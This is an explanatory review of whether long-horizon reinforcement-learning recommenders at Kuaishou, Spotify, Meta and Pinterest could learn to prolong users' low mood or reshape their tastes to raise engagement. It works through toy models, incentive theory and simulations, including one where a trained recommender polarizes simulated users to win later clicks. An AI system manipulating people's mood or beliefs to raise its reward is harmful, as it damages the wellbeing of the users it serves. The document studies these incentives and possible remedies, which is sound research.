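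Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR on simulated users. Their simulator, built from a public set of Kuaishou logs called KuaiRand, predicts how a user responds to videos, when the user leaves and on which of the next ten days the user returns. With γ = 0, a basic version of RLUR trained only on return time brought simulated users back after 2.001 days on average, and next-day retention was 0.596. With γ = 0.9, the average was 1.961 days and retention was 0.601.

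Since the discount within a session stays at 1, even the version with γ = 0 counts the rest of the session and the return gap after it. The comparison is therefore between optimizing for the next return and optimizing for about the next ten, and the longer horizon shortened the average return gap by just under an hour. The full system, with the watch-time critic and the other additions, shortened it by a further 1 hour and 40 minutes, to 1.892 days, with retention at 0.618. The simulator has no variable for mood, so the result can't show whether mood played any part.

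The live test compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure for tuning ranking weights. RLUR's lead in app opens grew steadily for 80 days, rose sharply between days 80 and 100, and then settled at 0.450%. Cai and colleagues don't explain the sharp rise. After day 100, RLUR also led by 0.2% in daily users, 0.053% in next-day retention and 0.063% in seven-day retention. They describe gains of 0.1% in daily users and 0.01% in retention as statistically significant on a short-video platform.

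For someone who opens the app ten times a day, a 0.450% increase in app opens is one extra visit every 22 days. On a platform with 400 million daily users, a 0.2% increase in daily users is 800,000 more people. App opens rose by more than twice the percentage that daily users did, so much of the gain probably came from people opening the app more often on days they would have used it anyway, which is behavior that the sum of return gaps rewards.

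The test is good evidence that RLUR as a whole brings people back more often. But it replaced the older method with the entire system at once, including the watch-time critic, so it doesn't show how much the return-gap reward or the 20-session horizon contributed. It also doesn't show why people came back.

### Kuaishou's other systems

A year earlier, Kuaishou's researchers had described a system that counts only what happens before the user leaves the app. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) made watch time the main goal and shares, downloads and comments side goals. They first trained a policy for the side goals alone, then trained the main policy to stay close to it. A discount factor (γ) of 0.95 worked best for watch time. Each step is one video, so this gives a horizon of about 20 videos, compared with 20 sessions for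 RLUR. For the side goals, γ = 0 worked best, so looking ahead helped only with watch time.

In a one-day live test, the RL ranker raised watch time by 0.336%, shares by 3.324% and downloads by 1.785% compared with a ranker trained without RL, but reduced comments by 0.618%. A simpler RL version, which added all the rewards together, raised watch time by 0.309% but reduced shares by 0.707% and comments by 1.313%. People can watch more while interacting less, which is one reason not to treat watch time as a measure of enjoyment.

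*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Kuaishou system that tracks the relationship between one user and one creator. The system receives a reward whenever the user clicks on the creator's content, watches enough of it, follows the creator or sends a gift during a live stream. Each behaviour has its own critic, a model that estimates future rewards. Gifts follow only about 0.01% of recommendations, so the system uses the more common behaviours to help it learn about the rare ones.

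A user may not come across the same creator again for weeks, and the engineers could match only 47% of interactions in the logs with the previous one. They therefore trained a model to predict the state of the user's relationship with the creator at their next interaction, and the system learns from that prediction. In simulation, the system worked best with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten interactions with the same creator.

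From July to October 2024, Li and colleagues tested a version of the system that optimized for follows and gifts on live streams in Kwai, another of the company's apps. Revenue rose by 38.64%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and the number of people who sent gifts in a given week rose by 5.37%. If lonely or dejected viewers rely on a favourite streamer for company and send gifts, the system is rewarded for those gifts too, and revenue figures don't show whether gifts came from those viewers or from happy fans.

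The effects on Kuaishou's short-video feed were much smaller. Watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. In Li and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, users of the new system watched more than six times as much as users of a click-based ranker. RLUR, which they also tested there, more than tripled session length while the click rate fell from 59% to 45%. A long-horizon system can accept fewer clicks now in exchange for more use later, though the simulated users had no moods to exploit. Given the gap between the simulated and live results, the size of an effect on simulated users is a poor guide to its size on real ones.

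Papers from 2026 show that retention can rise without a reward for short return gaps. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a search ranker trained with RL to take satisfaction into account, and compares it with an older RL ranker that optimized engagement. In a two-month test, users of the new ranker rephrased their searches 0.319% less often and watched for 0.611% longer, and its lead in retention kept growing for 60 days. *ConAlign* (2026) corrects for biases in the training data that hide some of a user's interests. It increased daily users by 0.069%, about a third of RLUR's gain, and also increased the variety of topics people engaged with.

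*SWIM* (2026) improves the step that picks the best of about 70 possible lists of videos. In a seven-day test on the main feed, whose users average more than two hours a day in the app, it raised time in the app by 0.351% and seven-day lifetime by 0.048%. RLUR raised seven-day retention by 0.063% after more than three months. Lifetime and retention aren't quite the same measure, but showing users better videos may be enough to produce gains of this size, without the system finding some hidden way to influence them.

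Kuaishou's newest generative systems don't necessarily optimize for the longer term either. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, point out that OneRec's RL stage trains the model to agree with an existing ranker rather than to maximize long-term reward. Their own system, developed at the Russian company VK, optimizes reward over a session of music, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It keeps several of the correction terms for later choices that YouTube's REINFORCE system dropped, so it should be better at learning from sequences of songs. They tested it only on a public dataset, where it had a higher estimated session reward than models that predict the next song.

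### Spotify: coming back to the same podcast

Spotify's podcast recommender looks 60 days ahead, further than RLUR does for most regular users, but asks a narrower question. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how it scores a show that a user has never heard:

Score = probability of listening × (1 + expected return days)

Return days are the later days within the 60-day window on which the user comes back to that show. Suppose a comedy podcast has a 10% chance of a first listen and 2 expected return days, while a history series has a 6% chance and 9 expected return days. A ranker that only predicts the first listen puts the comedy first. Spotify's formula scores the history series 0.6 and the comedy 0.3, so it puts the history series first.

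To estimate return days, the engineers look at people who discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, count the days on which they came back, and use supervised learning to predict this number from their tastes. Maystre and colleagues use RL theory to justify the formula as a single step of improvement on the existing policy, but the deployed system doesn't learn by RL.

In the first live test, a banner on the home screen recommended one podcast to each user for a week. Among users for whom the old and new methods could have picked different shows, the new method increased listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81% and the number of days people listened to it by 32%. Fewer people tried the recommended show under the new method. The second test ran for nine weeks and changed a whole row of recommendations. Its effect on total podcast listening built up over weeks, reaching a 1.7%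 increase by week 8.

The design largely leaves out any effect that the mood created by one recommendation might have on the rest of a user's listening. Its mathematical model gives each user a fixed chance of leaving Spotify, whatever the system recommends. It also assumes that recommending one show doesn't affect later listening to another. Maystre and colleagues accept that this isn't quite true, since a bad recommendation may annoy someone into closing the app. A gloomy podcast could still score well if its gloom brought people back to it, but it gets no credit for making them open Spotify more often.

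They chose this narrow target because the broader one is hard to learn. They compare estimating how one recommendation affects months of total use to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. In their illustrative experiments, focusing on return to one show cut the data needed by as much as a factor of 120,000. An effect through mood would usually be diffuse, the kind they avoided trying to estimate.

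### Meta: later purchases

Meta has used RL to account for later behaviour in advertising. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that already ranked items by combining the advertiser's bid with the predicted chance of a "conversion", such as a purchase or subscription. They added an estimate of all the conversions that would follow over about two weeks.

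The system learns this estimate with SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the value of each choice from the reward that followed and the estimated value of the user's next interaction. It keeps 15 days of data, which Xu and colleagues equate with a discount of about 0.8 per day. Because advertising brings in the revenue, they limited the new estimate to at most 8% of the total score. In a test with about 40 million people in each group, average weekly conversions still rose by 4% to 10% over six weeks.

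This system is rewarded for purchases and subscriptions, not for return visits or scrolling time in themselves, although a person has to come back to buy something later. Low mood would increase its reward only if it led people to buy or subscribe more.

### Pinterest: saved items and "rabbit holes"

Pinterest considered reinforcement learning (RL) for retention but chose simpler methods. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, explain that RL methods have trouble with sequences that last several days and contain thousands of recommended items. Their ranking model instead predicts whether the user will save an item and look at it again within a week. The ranking formula combines this prediction with others and gives it 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

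They tested this for two months with about 12 million people in each group. Active users rose by 0.10% and total time spent by 0.39%. Saves rose more for topics that people often revisit, such as beauty and architecture, and changed least favourably for topics such as finance, health and quotes. Rewarding return visits can therefore shift the mix of content without anyone choosing the new mix. These figures don't measure whether the shift was good or bad for users.

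Jiang and colleagues found in their logs that people who looked at a saved item sooner were active on more days in the following month. They caution that looking sooner may not have caused the extra activity, because active people may look sooner.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, by Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), describes a later Pinterest system that predicts what happens after a user taps an item. Users can follow a chain of related images from one to the next, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole". The system rewards items that lead to further saves, downloads or screenshots in the same session, and penalizes items that people open and abandon almost at once. In training, it also gives extra weight to engaging items outside a user's usual interests.

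To choose these rewards, Wang and colleagues searched the logs for behaviour that came before a change from at most one active day a week to at least three. Saves and deep exploration predicted the change. Light browsing across many topics was positively associated with it at first, but negatively associated after the researchers adjusted for how much people had seen. They also found that people came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. If this relationship were causal, a low mood that lengthened sessions would also bring people back sooner. But heavy users have both long sessions and short gaps, which could account for the whole pattern.

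In live tests, the reward for deeper sessions raised the number of weekly users by 0.1% and the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%. The penalty for abandoned items improved the home feed's overall figures, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were declining among less regular users. The engineers had counted every view shorter than one second as a failure, which suited regular users. When they used a half-second threshold for the others, the trends were positive in both groups. An average gain in engagement can hide a group that is losing interest, and presumably also one that is becoming unhappier.

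### Methods and measured outcomes

The Kuaishou systems in the table and Meta's system use RL in the strict sense, since they learn values that include later rewards. The Spotify and Pinterest systems use a learned proxy, a prediction of some later behaviour that the ranker adds to or multiplies with its other predictions. A proxy can also reward low mood, but only if low mood makes the predicted behaviour more likely, whereas RLUR's first critic credits any choice of weights that brings people back sooner.

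| System | Method | Target | Horizon | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou constrained RL (2022) | RL | Watch time, with interactions as side goals | About 20 videos | Watch time +0.336% |
| Kuaishou RLUR (2023) | RL | Short return gaps, watch time, interactions | About 20 sessions | App opens +0.450%, daily users +0.2% |
| Meta auction system (2023) | RL | Purchases and other conversions | About 15 days | Conversions +4% to +10% |
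| Spotify podcasts (2024) | Learned proxy | Days of return to one show | 60 days | Podcast listening +1.7% in week 8 |
| Kuaishou user-author system (2025) | RL | Clicks, views, follows and gifts for one creator | About ten interactions in simulation | Short-video watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest revisits (2025) | Learned proxy | Saved items that people look at again | 7 days | Active users +0.10% |
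| Pinterest downstream rewards (2026) | Learned proxy | Later actions in the session | Rest of the session | Weekly users about +0.1% |

These papers report only behavioural outcomes: minutes, visits, active users, saves, shares, follows, gifts and purchases. None reports mood or wellbeing, and none of the live tests surveyed users on how they felt or whether they were satisfied, as YouTube's system did. Several papers still treat retention as a sign of satisfaction. Cai and colleagues write that it "reflects user satisfaction", and Maystre and colleagues measure long-term satisfaction by the reward itself.

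Pinterest's 2026 tests come closest to measuring displeasure, since they also tracked how often people hid or reported items. Both rates fell under the penalty for abandoned items. But people hide or report particular items they object to, so someone who feels a little worse after every visit without minding any single picture has no reason to do either.

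## Theory: when low mood would raise long-term reward

Without data on mood, a small model can still show what would have to be true for low mood to raise a system's reward. The model below has two moods and two kinds of content. All of its numbers are invented, so they illustrate how the incentive works but can't be used to estimate its strength on any real platform.

### A model with two moods

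Each step is one session, which the user starts in a neutral or low mood. The system shows either ordinary or dispiriting content, and that choice affects how long the user watches and their mood at the start of the next session.

| Mood | Content | Minutes watched | Chance of low mood next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ordinary | 10 | 0.05 |
| Neutral | Dispiriting | 8 | 0.30 |
| Low | Ordinary | 11 | 0.60 |
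| Low | Dispiriting | 14 | 0.90 |

A user in a low mood therefore recovers with probability 0.40 after a session of ordinary content and 0.10 after a session of dispiriting content. On average, the low mood lasts 2.5 sessions with ordinary content and 10 with dispiriting content. Ten sessions is about two days for someone who opens the app five times a day.

The table is based on the assumptions that content changes mood and that low mood lengthens sessions, which are the first two links of the low-mood hypothesis. The remaining question is whether lowering any user's mood would then help a system maximize minutes.

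A short-sighted system (γ = 0) shows ordinary content to a user in a neutral mood, because that yields 10 minutes, compared with 8 for dispiriting content. But it shows dispiriting content to a user in a low mood, because that yields 14 minutes, compared with 11 for ordinary content. It therefore prolongs low moods that began for other reasons.

For a system with a longer horizon, let V(neutral) and V(low) be the discounted minutes it can expect from a user in each mood, counting this session and all later ones. Dispiriting content costs 2 minutes with a neutral user and raises the chance of low mood next time from 0.05 to 0.30, an increase of 0.25. Lowering the user's mood pays when

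γ × 0.25 × [V(low) − V(neutral)] > 2

A recommendation that makes low mood more likely raises long-term reward only if the discount factor, times the increase in the probability of low mood, times the extra value of a user in low mood, exceeds the minutes lost now.

To find the extra value, start from the short-sighted policy. A low user watches 4 minutes more in the current session (14 against 10). The next session begins in low mood with probability 0.90 for the low user and 0.05 for the neutral one, so 0.85 of the difference in value carries over. The difference is therefore 4 + 0.85γ times itself, which gives

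V(low) − V(neutral) = 4 / (1 − 0.85γ)

At γ = 0.5, the difference is 7 minutes and the left side of the rule is 0.9, well below 2. At γ = 0.95, the difference is 20.8 minutes and the left side is 4.9. The two sides are equal at γ = 2/2.7, or about 0.74. Above that, the best policy is to show everyone dispiriting content all the time.

| Policy | Sessions in low mood, long run | Average minutes per session |
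|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary content | 11% | 10.1 |
| Short-sighted (γ = 0) | 33% | 11.3 |
| Long horizon (γ above 0.74) | 75% | 12.5 |

The short-sighted system triples the time users spend in low mood without ever pushing anyone into it.

The threshold also depends heavily on how long moods last. If users in low mood recovered with a probability of 0.45 or more even after dispiriting content, lowering mood would not raise long-term reward at any discount factor below 1, because the mood would lift before the system had made up the 2 minutes it lost. Kuaishou's discount factor of 0.95 between sessions is above the 0.74 threshold, but that comparison means little without real recovery rates.

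A system doesn't have to detect users' mood to find the long-horizon policy here, because that policy is the same for everyone. Suppose a platform gave one group of initially neutral users only dispiriting content and another only ordinary content. The group given dispiriting content would watch less in the first two sessions and more from the third on. Its total viewing would overtake the other group's in the fifth session.

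### When low users leave for good

In the model so far, users never leave. Now suppose that after each session 1% of neutral users and 5% of low users delete the app for good, and that the system assigns zero future reward to users who have left. A user who stayed neutral would then last 100 sessions on average, and one who stayed low would last 20.

At γ = 0.95 a neutral user is now worth about 161 minutes and a low user about 152. The incentive has reversed, because lowering a user's mood would lose the system 2 minutes immediately and leave it with a less valuable user. With these departure rates, lowering mood doesn't raise long-term reward at any discount factor, because a short horizon gives too little weight to the extra minutes and a long one counts too many of the departures.

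The reversal can happen at departure rates below 5%. With γ at 0.95 and 1% of neutral users leaving after each session, lowering mood raises long-term reward only if fewer than about 2.3% of users in low mood leave. Between 2.3% and 3.5%, a user in low mood is still worth more than a neutral one, but not by enough to make up for the 2 minutes. Above 3.5%, the neutral user is worth more. A difference of one or two percentage points in the departure rate can therefore decide whether the system gains from lowering mood.

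After the reversal, the system still shows dispiriting content to users in low mood at γ = 0.95, because the immediate gain of 3 minutes outweighs a later loss of 2.4 minutes. It switches them to ordinary content only when γ exceeds about 0.954.

All this assumes that the system counts departures. If it learned only from users who came back, its data would include the longer sessions in low mood but none of the deletions, and it would behave as in the first version of the model. At γ = 0.95, it would show everyone dispiriting content and get about 141 minutes from a neutral user instead of 161. A system can therefore learn to lower users' mood even when this reduces use of the platform.

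*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about users leaving. In its model, a user's state is the sum of their past experiences with the app. An active user stays active with a probability *f* that rises with that sum, and an inactive user returns with probability (1 − *c*) × *f*, where *c* is "friction". The paper shows that this model is equivalent to one in which nobody leaves but the discount factor depends on the user's state.

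In the two-mood model departures are permanent, so *c* = 1 and the discount factor is γ times the chance of staying. At γ = 0.95, this factor is 0.9405 for a neutral user and 0.9025 for a user in low mood, giving horizons of about 17 and 10 sessions. Low mood makes each session longer but shortens the period over which the system can earn reward.

If there is no friction (*c* = 0), people who drop out come back as readily as active users stay. With the same numbers, Calvano and colleagues' formula makes the user in low mood more valuable again, at about 234 minutes compared with 215, so lowering mood raises long-term reward. The reversal therefore depends on people leaving and staying away. A user who deletes the app in a bad week and reinstalls it the next day barely reduces that reward.

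### Return gaps instead of minutes

A system rewarded for short gaps between visits, like the one Cai and colleagues built at Kuaishou, follows the same rule with hours in place of minutes. Lowering a user's mood raises long-term reward if the total discounted reduction in later gaps exceeds any delay the dispiriting content causes now. The system gains from low mood if dejected users reach for their phones sooner, but it gains from keeping users cheerful if dejection makes them stay in bed and ignore their phones.

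The return-gap version is more worrying because the incentive to lower mood can remain even at γ = 0. In the minutes model, lowering a neutral user's mood could increase reward only from the next session onwards, so γ = 0 removed the incentive. Kuaishou's system, however, counts the gap after a session in full even at γ = 0. If low mood makes users return sooner, ending a session on something sad would increase the reward even for a system optimized only up to the next visit.

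Kuaishou's system also earns reward for watch time, so if low mood lengthened sessions but delayed the next visit, total reward could rise or fall. The risk of users leaving would give the system less incentive to avoid low mood than in the minutes model, because the cap on return gaps limits the penalty when a user leaves.

### Models in which satisfaction is the state

Most published models of this kind track satisfaction with the service, and nearly all assume that unhappy users use it less. The closest to the two-mood model is in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, by Google researchers Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019). The system recommends two kinds of item, "Choc", which is immediately appealing but wears users out, and "Kale", which is less appealing but builds satisfaction. It can't observe satisfaction directly.

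Each Kale item adds 1 to a running score *p* and each Choc item subtracts 1, after the old score has shrunk by a factor β. Satisfaction is an S-shaped function of the score:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

τ sets how sharply satisfaction responds. Expected engagement is *s* times the item's appeal. As an invented example, let β be 0.9, τ be 0.2, and the appeal of Choc and Kale be 10 and 7. A user who sees only Kale approaches a satisfaction of 0.88 and an engagement of 6.2 per item. One who sees only Choc falls to 0.12 and 1.2.

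A long-horizon system in this model recommends Kale to dissatisfied users until their satisfaction is high enough, then switches to Choc. The two-mood model gives the opposite result because it assumes that low mood lengthens sessions, whereas this model assumes that low satisfaction reduces engagement with everything. Mladenov and colleagues cite some evidence for their assumption. In earlier tests, changes in the quality and number of ads slowly shifted people's readiness to click over several months, and more varied YouTube recommendations had similarly slow, lasting effects on engagement.

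Other models make the same assumption:

- *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) gives the example of clickbait, which wins a click now but makes the user less happy with the system and less likely to click later.
- Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, let dissatisfied users leave and never come back.
- In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), people visit more often after good recommendations and drift away after a run of poor ones.

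These models show that optimizing over a long horizon can protect users when the state that matters is satisfaction with the app, which is the argument platforms usually make for optimizing retention. They don't refute the low-mood hypothesis, because satisfaction with an app differs from mood.

Even in these models the protection has limits. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the most profitable content can be bad for the user's experience. For a simplified case, they prove that the best policy either moves satisfaction to a level at which the chance of staying changes and holds it there, or keeps showing the most profitable content while satisfaction falls indefinitely. The second policy is best when the system earns more from that content than it loses from users leaving, not because dissatisfaction itself is profitable.

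Mladenov and colleagues also explain why a system may fail to learn a real incentive. In their model, the long-term values of Choc and Kale are close together at every level of satisfaction. When they added noise to the system's estimate of satisfaction, a learner could hardly tell the two apart except at the highest levels. The two-mood model has the same difficulty, since at γ = 0.95, with nobody leaving, switching one neutral session to dispiriting content adds a net 2.9 minutes to an expected total of about 220.

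Their solution is to make the system recommend one kind of item for several steps in a row, so that small differences add up and become visible. This works for any slow effect on the user, so it would presumably make it easier for the system to learn that low mood prolongs use, not only that satisfaction does.

A few models represent emotion directly. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) simulates users with three hidden states, including emotional satisfaction. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) also rewards a recommender for improving users' emotions. It simulated 1,000 users over 30 days. An ordinary engagement model chose the videos until a user had been in a negative state for about three days, and then an RL policy that balanced engagement with emotional recovery took over.

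But the system infers those emotions from behaviour. Frequent interaction and steady viewing count as "happy", passive use with little engagement as "disappointed", and a lot of scrolling with little watching as "stressed". An unhappy user who watches sad videos to the end would probably count as happy. Because the system treats engagement as a sign of happiness, the simulation can't test whether low mood prolongs use.

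### The argument from causal influence diagrams

The two-mood model needs numbers that nobody has. A more general approach requires knowing only which variables affect which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which nodes represent the system's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, and arrows run from causes to effects. In the two-mood model, arrows run from today's content to tomorrow's mood and from tomorrow's mood to tomorrow's minutes.

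They define an "instrumental control incentive" to capture whether a system can affect its reward by way of some variable *X*. Take the best policy, and imagine that *X* alone responds as if the system had made a different decision *d*, while everything else responds to the decision it really made. The system has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, some such *d* would change the expected reward:

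E[reward, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[reward]

They then prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to a reward. One of their examples is about users' emotions, which are close to mood. A recommender may get more clicks by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

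Kasirzadeh and Evans applied this method to RL recommenders and added the user's hidden state to the standard diagram. They worry about the path from a recommendation to the hidden state, then to the next record of behaviour, and then to a later reward. They consider paths that run only through the record harmless, because a system is supposed to earn reward that way. They write mostly about opinions and interests, but mood fits the same place in the diagram.

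If recommendations affect the hidden state, and the hidden state affects later behaviour, the path exists for any system that counts later rewards, however its engineers design the record. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a way to train AI agents on short-term goals, proves the corresponding result about time horizons. An ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained by the paper's method has an incentive to control only the current ones.

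The path shows that an incentive to influence mood is possible. A diagram allows an incentive if at least one set of numbers consistent with its arrows would produce it, but a real system may have different numbers. In the two-mood model with γ = 0.95, the system gains from low mood when 1% of users in low mood leave and loses when 5% do, even though the arrows are the same in both cases. At about 3.5%, the two moods are worth the same to the system, so it would gain nothing by changing a user's next mood. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives.

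### The definition of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if influencing the hidden state in some way would raise the system's expected reward. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change the user. They state that the first condition is necessary for the second but not sufficient. The learner in their simulation of political news met both conditions.

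The second definition gives researchers a clear test, at least in a simulation, where they can train the same system with and without the arrow from recommendations to users. It says nothing about direction, though, and the two-mood model shows why that matters. If content couldn't affect mood, the best policy at any γ would be the short-sighted one, with ordinary content for neutral users and dispiriting content for low ones. The definition compares each system with that policy:

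| System | What it does | Exploits tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95, nobody leaves | Pushes neutral users into low mood | Yes |
| γ = 0.95, 5% of low users leave | Feeds low users dispiriting content | No |
| γ = 0.97, 5% of low users leave | Helps low users recover | Yes |

The definition correctly includes the first system. But it also includes the third, which cheers people up to keep them coming back, and excludes the second, which prolongs low moods. It tests only whether a system uses its influence over people, regardless of whether that influence harms them.

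### Removing the incentive

To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts, instead of the clicks users make. If that model represents users as they were before the system influenced them, the system gains nothing by changing them.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers usually train such a model on past behaviour, which already includes people's reactions to earlier recommendations. If people who had just watched sad videos tended to keep watching, the model would predict more viewing after sad videos, and the reward would again depend on how recommendations influence users. The diagram looks the same whether or not this happens, so the paper concludes that this kind of analysis can be trusted only under extra assumptions about where the parts of the system come from. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated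 the problem and suggested training the model on posts that users see one at a time.

Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a different problem, in which a system that relies on an old model of a user keeps showing too little politics after the user becomes interested in it for reasons of their own. Such a system would also show too little of what suits a user whose mood has lifted since the model was trained.

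Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a more general remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and that deliberate influence could easily do harm. The system maximizes only the reward that doesn't come through the delicate part. To calculate that reward, the designers replace the delicate part's real response with a "natural" course that doesn't depend on the system's current choice. They can simulate that course under a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold it fixed.

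In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent trained with the new objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

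The remedy has the same strength and weakness in the two-mood model. The system does not account for how its choice affects mood, so it shows neutral users ordinary content, which yields 10 minutes rather than 8, and low users dispiriting content, which yields 14 rather than 11. These are the same choices the short-sighted system makes, and its users spend a third of their sessions in low mood. The remedy also removes any incentive to help low users recover, which the ordinary long-horizon system has when enough of them leave and γ is above 0.954.

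Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if side effects are unlikely to harm it, and they say their method is safe only for stable states. They tested it in a simulated recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article, and treated users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. If real moods respond to content as directly as these preferences do, mood isn't stable either.

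The method also requires designers to know which variables affect which and to observe the delicate state at least partly, which Farquhar and colleagues accept can be hard for psychological states. Experiments can't measure the required quantity beyond a single step. Measuring it would require a user whose mood responded to one recommendation while everything else about them responded to another, and no A/B test can produce such a user. Designers therefore have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

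Cutting one path may not be enough. An earlier version of Everitt and colleagues' work, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), notes that removing an incentive over one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. A system with no incentive to lower mood might still gain from keeping people up late, with much the same result if lack of sleep makes them sad.

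Path-specific objectives make most sense for things like political beliefs, where a platform shouldn't decide which values are better. Mood is an easier case. Most people don't want to feel low for days, even if they sometimes want a sad film, so a platform could penalize low mood directly. In the two-mood model, with γ at 0.95 and nobody leaving, a penalty of 2.4 minutes for each session in low mood is enough to stop the system from pushing neutral users into low mood. A penalty of about 6 minutes also makes it show ordinary content to users already in low mood. To apply either penalty, the platform would need at least a rough idea of which users are in low mood.

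## Simulations: what long-horizon learners do to simulated users

Researchers use simulated users to study whether a recommender learns to depress people, because training one on real users to find out would be unethical. They write rules for how a user responds to an item and how the item changes the user, then train a recommender and observe what it does. These simulations can show that a learner exploits an effect when the effect exists, but not that real people respond in the same way, because the researchers wrote the effect into the rules.

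The most detailed experiments simulate political opinions and tastes rather than mood. They are still relevant because, as in the two-mood model, the recommender can give up some reward now to get a user who brings in more later.

### Polarizing users to get more clicks

In the experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, while the centrist clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the others.

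One more rule makes tampering possible. Each time left-wing users see a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on later left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users who see left-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from studies in which people who saw a lot of content from the other side became more polarized.

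Suppose, for example, that the factor is always 1.1 (an invented value). Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it raises the click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 44%, so eight left-wing posts make up the loss. Thirty left-wing posts would bring in 12 clicks, while seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring in about 18.

The recommender uses Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the total future reward of each option in each situation and corrects the estimates as it goes. Its discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts for 97% as much as the first. It observes only how many posts it has shown the user from each source and how many of those the user clicked on, not the user's opinions.

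The trained recommender showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing content in about the first quarter of the posts, which helped it identify what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, even though they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the rule doesn't affect, got posts that suited their initial tastes. The same three phases appeared with users whose opinions didn't match any of the five kinds in training.

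The recommender chose an item that polarized people over one they were likely to click on, which is the behaviour that the reply to zdgroff's forum post proposed looking for.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the RL recommender earned little more total reward than a crude baseline, which picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then always uses whichever has done best so far. They find it worrying that the RL recommender kept settling on a polarizing strategy when a gentler one did about as well. But the baseline polarizes people too, because about a third of its random posts come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore shows only that polarizing people systematically added little reward over polarizing them by chance in this simulation.

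The learner's task was also easy, with three options, 30 steps and as many practice users as it needed. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, a guarantee that the larger neural-network versions used in industry lack. The experiment therefore shows what the best policy looks like under their rule, but it provides little evidence about whether a system as large as YouTube's would find such a policy.

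### Shifting tastes, and what it costs to prevent it

Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained with RL for the long run, a comparison the political experiment lacks. Each simulated user's tastes are represented by a direction on a circle, and an item engages the user more the closer it lies to that direction. At each step the recommender offers a selection and the user picks one item. The user's tastes then shift slightly towards what the user expects to see in future, since it is convenient to like what is on offer.

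All the users start with tastes near 130°. They choose less randomly when their tastes point towards 80°, and even less randomly towards 270°, so they are easier to serve there. This is a small example of Russell's mechanism, in which a recommender gains by moving people to where they are predictable.

Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender in three ways. The first column of the table shows the engagement it got. The second shows the value of the same items judged by the tastes users had at the start, and the third shows their value judged by the tastes users would have developed with a random recommender, which the researchers call "natural" tastes.

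| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

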